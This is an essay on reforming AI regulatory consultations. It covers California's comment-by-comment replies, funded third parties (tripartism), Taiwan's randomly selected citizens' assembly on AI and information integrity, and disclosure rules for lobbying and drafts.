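AI consultations have been one-sided. Outsiders often could not tell what happened to their comments, companies met separately with regulators, consumer and worker groups were short of staff, and the individuals who replied were rarely typical of the public. Regulators in several fields have tried to fix these problems, but few have measured whether their changes worked.

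### A reply to every comment

The California Government Code requires a state agency that adopts a regulation to summarise every objection and recommendation, and explain how it changed the text in response or why it didn't. The state's data protection authority, the California Privacy Protection Agency, did this for its rules on automated decision-making. The rules apply when a business lets technology make significant decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job or a home. The business must tell people beforehand, let them opt out, and assess the risks.

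The California Privacy Protection Agency's iterative consultation took eight months, according to the timetable in its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*. The agency published its proposal on 22 November 2024 and took comments until 19 February 2025, extending the original deadline because of the Los Angeles wildfires. It published a revised text on 9 May, took more comments until 2 June, and adopted the rules on 24 July.

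The California Privacy Protection Agency's replies to the second round of comments alone fill 141 pages in its *FSOR Appendix B*. Each row of its table gives the section of the rules, the comment numbers, a summary of the comments and the agency's answer. Similar comments share a row, so one answer on the meaning of "human involvement" covers twelve comments.

An agency's reply to a comment can be useful even when the agency doesn't change the text. In three comments, people asked the agency to require that human reviewers have enough time and resources to check a machine's output. The agency refused to add the words, but replied that the duty to analyse the output already "includes devoting the necessary time and resources". Workers can now quote that reply if, for example, their employer gives reviewers only ten seconds per case.

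The table also shows that counting refusals is a poor way to measure responsiveness. Some commenters wanted the rules to cover profiling only when it replaces or substantially replaces human decisions. The agency began its answer by disagreeing with them, but ended by reporting that it had added almost exactly the words they proposed. In nine of the first 13 rows, the answer opens with "The Agency disagrees with this comment"; the other four respond to people who supported the revised text. Of the nine disagreements, seven are with people who thought the rules went too far and two with people who thought they were too weak.

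This satisfied neither side. In its May revision the agency had deleted the definition of artificial intelligence, removed references to deepfakes and generative models from the rules on risk assessment, and narrowed the scope from technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision to technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" one. Consumer Reports (2025) asked it to restore several protections, including a requirement that businesses check whether their physical or biological profiling works and whether it discriminates. The agency made no further substantive changes. Consumer Watchdog's *CA Privacy Agency OKs Watered Down Algorithmic Regulations* warned that companies could escape the rules by having people monitor decisions in name only. CalChamber (2025), the state's main business lobby, complained that the board had "seemingly ignored some 400 pages of public comments".

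A regulator can explain itself thoroughly and still weaken its rules. The explanation may also come after the decision. The final statement records the board's vote, so the agency must have finished it afterwards. A table of comments doesn't show pressure applied outside the consultation. CalChamber mentions suggestions that Governor Newsom and some two dozen legislators made that spring, but the agency attributes its May changes only to "public comments and further consideration".

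The main burden is staff time. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) received 1,342 comments from 66 stakeholders on its paper about AI in drug development (Al-Faruque, 2024, *EMA adopts reflection paper on AI/ML in drug development*). At 15 minutes each, answering them would take one person about nine weeks. A regulator can manage that, but it would not have fitted into the 21 days that the Code's chairs had between receiving comments on their first draft and publishing the second. Grouping similar comments, as California did, cuts the work considerably.

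In September 2024, the EMA described its main changes, such as a longer glossary and new terms to avoid confusion with the AI Act's "high risk", and put off requests for more detail until it wrote formal guidelines. By February 2026 it had not published even a concept paper for its guidance on AI in clinical development, according to its meeting notes (EMA, 2026). Putting off a request is a stated reason for not acting on it, but without a date it is hard to tell from a refusal. The ICO promised less in its *Response to the consultation series on generative AI*, saying openly that it was not responding to "all individual points raised by respondents".

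### Funding a third party

Explaining decisions doesn't help groups that could not afford to comment. The best-known proposal for them is "tripartism", from Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite wanted the law to give a public-interest group three rights:

- to see all the information that the regulator has;
- to sit at the table when the regulator and the firm negotiate;
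- to sue or prosecute under the same law as the regulator.

Their argument starts from a dilemma about regulators who know their industry well. They treat regulation as a repeated game, in which the firm either complies or evades, and the regulator either cooperates or punishes. Each does best by defecting while the other cooperates (a payoff of *T*), next best if both cooperate (*R*), worse if both defect (*P*), and worst by cooperating alone (*S*). Their earlier article, *Tripartism* (1991), gives the conditions under which cooperation can last:

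δ > (T − R) ÷ (T − P) and δ > (T − R) ÷ (R − S)

Here δ is the weight a player puts on the next round, which depends partly on how likely there is to be one. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the two thresholds are 1/2 and 2/3, so δ must exceed 2/3. If an agency rotates its inspectors so that a firm has only an even chance of meeting the same one again, δ falls below 2/3 and cooperation breaks down. Agencies rotate staff anyway, because repeated contact between the same few people also allows capture and corruption to develop. The AI Office supervises a few dozen providers and meets most of the Code's signatories in the Taskforce, conditions that strongly favour both cooperation and capture.

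Ayres and Braithwaite propose keeping the close relationship between regulator and firm but adding a third party to watch it. The third party can itself take a firm to court, and can embarrass a regulator that lets a firm off. It can have its own interest in the outcome. Ayres and Braithwaite suggest that car rental companies might be well placed to defend the quality of cars, or flour millers to challenge a cosy deal on wheat prices. By the same logic, a bank that builds on another company's AI model might be a good critic of that model's developer.

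The industry can capture the watchdog too. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore argue that the position should be contestable, so that rival groups, and rivals within the group, can accuse the incumbent of being too lenient and replace it. *Self-interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of their book, argues that they still underestimate how subtly interest groups exert influence and that their proposals are therefore unlikely to improve regulation.

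The people who proposed tripartism point out two further limits. They call their case for it "purely theoretical", and they designed it for enforcing existing rules. They thought one group would be too narrow for writing rules. The Code illustrates the problem, since a group worried about catastrophic risk and a group worried about discrimination would have used the single seat to pursue different concerns. Tripartism would suit the Signatory Taskforce better, because its members discuss how to apply a finished text.

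Parts of the idea have been in use for decades. By the early 1990s, most Australian states had given elected union safety representatives the right to accompany workplace inspectors, or a similar right. In the United States, the EPA tried negotiating draft rules with industry and public-interest groups together. According to *Tripartism*, this was well received as an alternative to litigation, but critics called it a closed shop.

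Rights are of little use to a group that can't pay anyone to exercise them, and Ayres and Braithwaite say that tripartism fails where the weaker party has no power base or information. One long-running example of funded participation is the consumer liaison programme that the US National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which brings state regulators together, has run since 1992. The programme had 20 funded and 14 unfunded representatives in 2019, according to Insurance Journal's *NAIC Names 34 Insurance Consumer Representatives for 2019* (2019), and NAIC lists 23 funded ones for 2026. Organisations that get significant money from the insurance industry can't take part.

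The programme is cheap because it pays only for flights, hotels and meals. Representatives volunteer their time or are paid by their employers, so the programme mainly helps organisations that already have an expert. The NAIC also chooses the representatives, which gives regulators a say in who criticises them. Daniel Schwarcz's *Preventing capture through consumer empowerment programs* gives the theoretical case for such schemes, which is that each consumer has too little at stake to organise, while a handful of firms can easily coordinate. But the number of representatives doesn't show whether they changed any rules.

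Public advocates cost more than travel grants but can do more. Many American states have a consumer advocate's office, with lawyers and economists who argue for households when an electricity company asks to raise its prices. California's utilities commission can also order a company to pay the costs of an outside group that made a substantial contribution to a decision. Unlike a travel grant, this rewards useful evidence, but the group has to cover its own costs until it is reimbursed, and customers eventually pay through their bills.

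A method that takes fewer resources dates from the early 1980s, when one of the two authors worked at the Australian Federation of Consumer Organizations. The federation could sit on only about 50 standards committees at a time. For some others, it declined the seat "for the time being" and asked for drafts and minutes, so that committee members knew someone was reading and the federation could step in if things went wrong. Participants in the Code might have done the same with the minutes of the provider workshops if they had received them.

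### Citizens chosen at random

Open calls attract people with a stake or a strong opinion. Organizers of a citizens' panel instead invite people at random, give them information and time to discuss it, and then ask what they think.

Taiwan held the best-documented deliberative poll on AI on 23 March 2024. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *"Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity" Citizens' Deliberative Assembly* describes how it worked. The organisers texted 200,000 random phone numbers and got 1,760 valid replies. From these they picked people to match the population by age, gender and region, and 447 took part online in 44 groups of about ten. The groups watched two short videos, discussed how large platforms should deal with AI-generated falsehoods, and each sent two questions to a panel of experts. *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* (Liu, 2024)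 reports that 436 participants completed the same survey before and after the event.

The ministry published the later figures and the size of each change, from which the earlier ones follow.

| Proposal | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms must disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content | 83.1% | 55.6% |
| Suspend AI systems that breach integrity standards until someone has fixed them | 90.4% | 83.5% |
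| Fine platforms heavily for harmful misuse of AI | 89.9% | 85.5% |
| An independent civic group should oversee fact-checking | 83.7% | 79.4% |
| Platforms should bear the primary responsibility | 88.5% | 85.3% |
| The government should bear the primary responsibility | 87.2% | 86.2% |

Support for most of the proposals fell, and support for algorithm disclosure fell very sharply. The ministry does not explain why, but the experts may have raised trade secrets or the danger of helping people evade detection. Campaigners who expect a panel to endorse stricter rules may be disappointed. Still, discussion does not seem to have simply made people more lenient, because over 80% backed fines and suspensions afterwards. The last two rows show that the survey let people give "primary" responsibility to both sides, so the answers would be of little use to an official who had to choose between self-regulation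 and state supervision.

The sample was also less representative than the method suggests. Under 1% of the people texted sent a valid reply, and those who did were probably more interested in the subject than the rest. About 88% of participants had a college degree or more, and 93% needed a computer or the internet for work, although the organisers had aimed for 54%. The organisers weighted the results by gender, age and region, but not by education.

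The afternoon also did not make participants experts. Their average score on the knowledge quiz rose from 3.5 to 4.0 correct answers. This matters less when the regulator needs to know the public's values, such as on who should pay when a platform spreads a fake video, than when it faces a technical question, such as whether a watermark survives editing.

The effect on policy is harder to judge. Audrey Tang, the digital minister at the time, says over 85% of the participants were happy with a bundle of policies, that the rest could live with it, and that it became law two months later. Tang adds that, according to official sources, deepfake investment scams fell by more than 94% in 2025. Tang also says that people had to convince the nine others at their table before an idea went forward.

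The ministry claims less in its own report. It records no vote on a bundle, and says that the results correspond to an anti-fraud bill the cabinet had recently proposed. Focus Taiwan's *Cabinet proposes making major online platforms liable for fraudulent content* (2024) dates the cabinet's approval to 9 May, 47 days after the assembly, and parliament still had to pass the bill. The assembly may have helped by giving the government confidence to impose duties on foreign platforms. But officials were probably working on the bill already, and a fall in scams would show that the law worked, not that the assembly caused it. The ministry raised the participants' concerns with large AI companies on 17 April, and the companies were positive about submitting their models to Taiwan's evaluation centre.

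Panels are quick enough for AI. The Taiwanese organisers held the assembly less than seven weeks after their expert advisory meeting on 6 February. But it is easy to hold a panel at the wrong time. Belgium, which held the presidency of the Council of the EU in early 2024, brought together 60 randomly chosen citizens over three weekends to discuss AI. Negotiators had settled the AI Act the previous December, so the citizens' recommendations could affect only what came after it.

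### Open meetings and equal access to drafts

Companies gained most from private contact with the drafters while the Code was being written. Officials can reduce that advantage without hiring anyone by publishing who they met and what was said, making participants declare who pays them, and releasing each draft to everyone at once.

The EMA and the national medicines agencies do some of this in their joint group on AI. The first meeting with industry, on 7 November 2025, included 22 trade associations. The EMA asked them to agree on 12 standing representatives and kept the others on the mailing list (EMA, 2025). The summary notes are dated six days after the meeting. The notes of the June 2026 meeting show which guidance the agency was working on and which report was about to appear (EMA, 2026). Patient groups can use this information to prepare, though they still don't attend the meetings.

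Some disclosure rules also cover lobbying. The US Federal Communications Commission generally requires people who lobby its officials about a pending rule to file a public summary of the conversation within two business days. Germany's lobby register made Microsoft's paper on the third draft of the Code public. Without the register, the other participants might never have known what the company argued.

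Declarations of interest would settle some disputes that counting people cannot. For example, a list of consultants' clients would show more clearly how balanced the European standards committees are. The NAIC's ban on industry-funded groups shows that a regulator can enforce a rule about funding without excluding the industry itself. After interviewing experts on corporate influence, Wei and colleagues recommended similar transparency and ethics requirements, independent funding for AI research, and more access to policymaking for civil society.

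Companies reasonably object that they speak less freely on the record. An engineer should not have to explain in public how a safeguard fails. But summaries can omit such details, and if Microsoft, for example, asked for fewer reports of near-misses, they could still record that. A more serious problem is that people who dislike disclosure find other routes, such as a trade association, a friendly think tank or a dinner. Releasing drafts to everyone at the same time has no such drawback and costs almost nothing, so regulators have little reason not to do it.

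### Which remedy for which problem

| Problem | Remedy that addresses it best | What the remedy leaves as it was |
|---|---|---|
| People can't find out what happened to their comments | A reply to every comment | Who comments, and how the regulator weighs them |
| Some groups can't afford to take part | Funded participation or a public advocate | The choice of who speaks for the public |
| Respondents are unlike the general public | A randomly selected panel | Facts that only companies know |
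| Companies make their case in private | Disclosure, and the same drafts for everyone | Companies' larger staff and better data |

These problems have different causes, so fixing one may not fix the others. Aaronson and Moreno's eight recommended reforms include advertising consultations more widely and holding regular online town halls. Those would bring in more people, but Australia already held large live events, and if regulators don't reply to the extra comments, more people will hear nothing back.

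For frontier risk, replies and disclosure rules would mostly help outsiders to follow an argument whose evidence they can't see. A randomly selected panel could bring in people who would otherwise not take part, since hardly anyone has a personal reason to write to a regulator about engineered pandemics. Four hundred citizens can't say how likely a model is to help a terrorist, but they can say how much risk they would accept in return for faster progress, and who should bear the cost of extra testing. At present, companies mostly make that judgement in their own safety policies.

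Tripartism would do the most to improve the evidence. Developers already have to send the AI Office data through information requests and incident reports, but only officials see these submissions. A funded third party with the same access could tell officials which tests were weak and which questions they had missed. It would need people who understand model evaluations, but there are few of them, and many have worked for the companies or been paid by them.

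It would also need an exception to one of Ayres and Braithwaite's rules. They wanted every member of the public-interest group to see what the regulator sees, and information about regulatory deals to circulate freely among many such groups, so that rivals would notice if one had been captured. Nobody should circulate test results on pathogens that widely. But if only a few vetted experts can see them, the experts overseeing the most dangerous subject will be the hardest to replace. The regulator could reduce this problem by publishing the experts' names, funding and conclusions, with a list of what it had withheld, much as METR did after its assessment of Anthropic.
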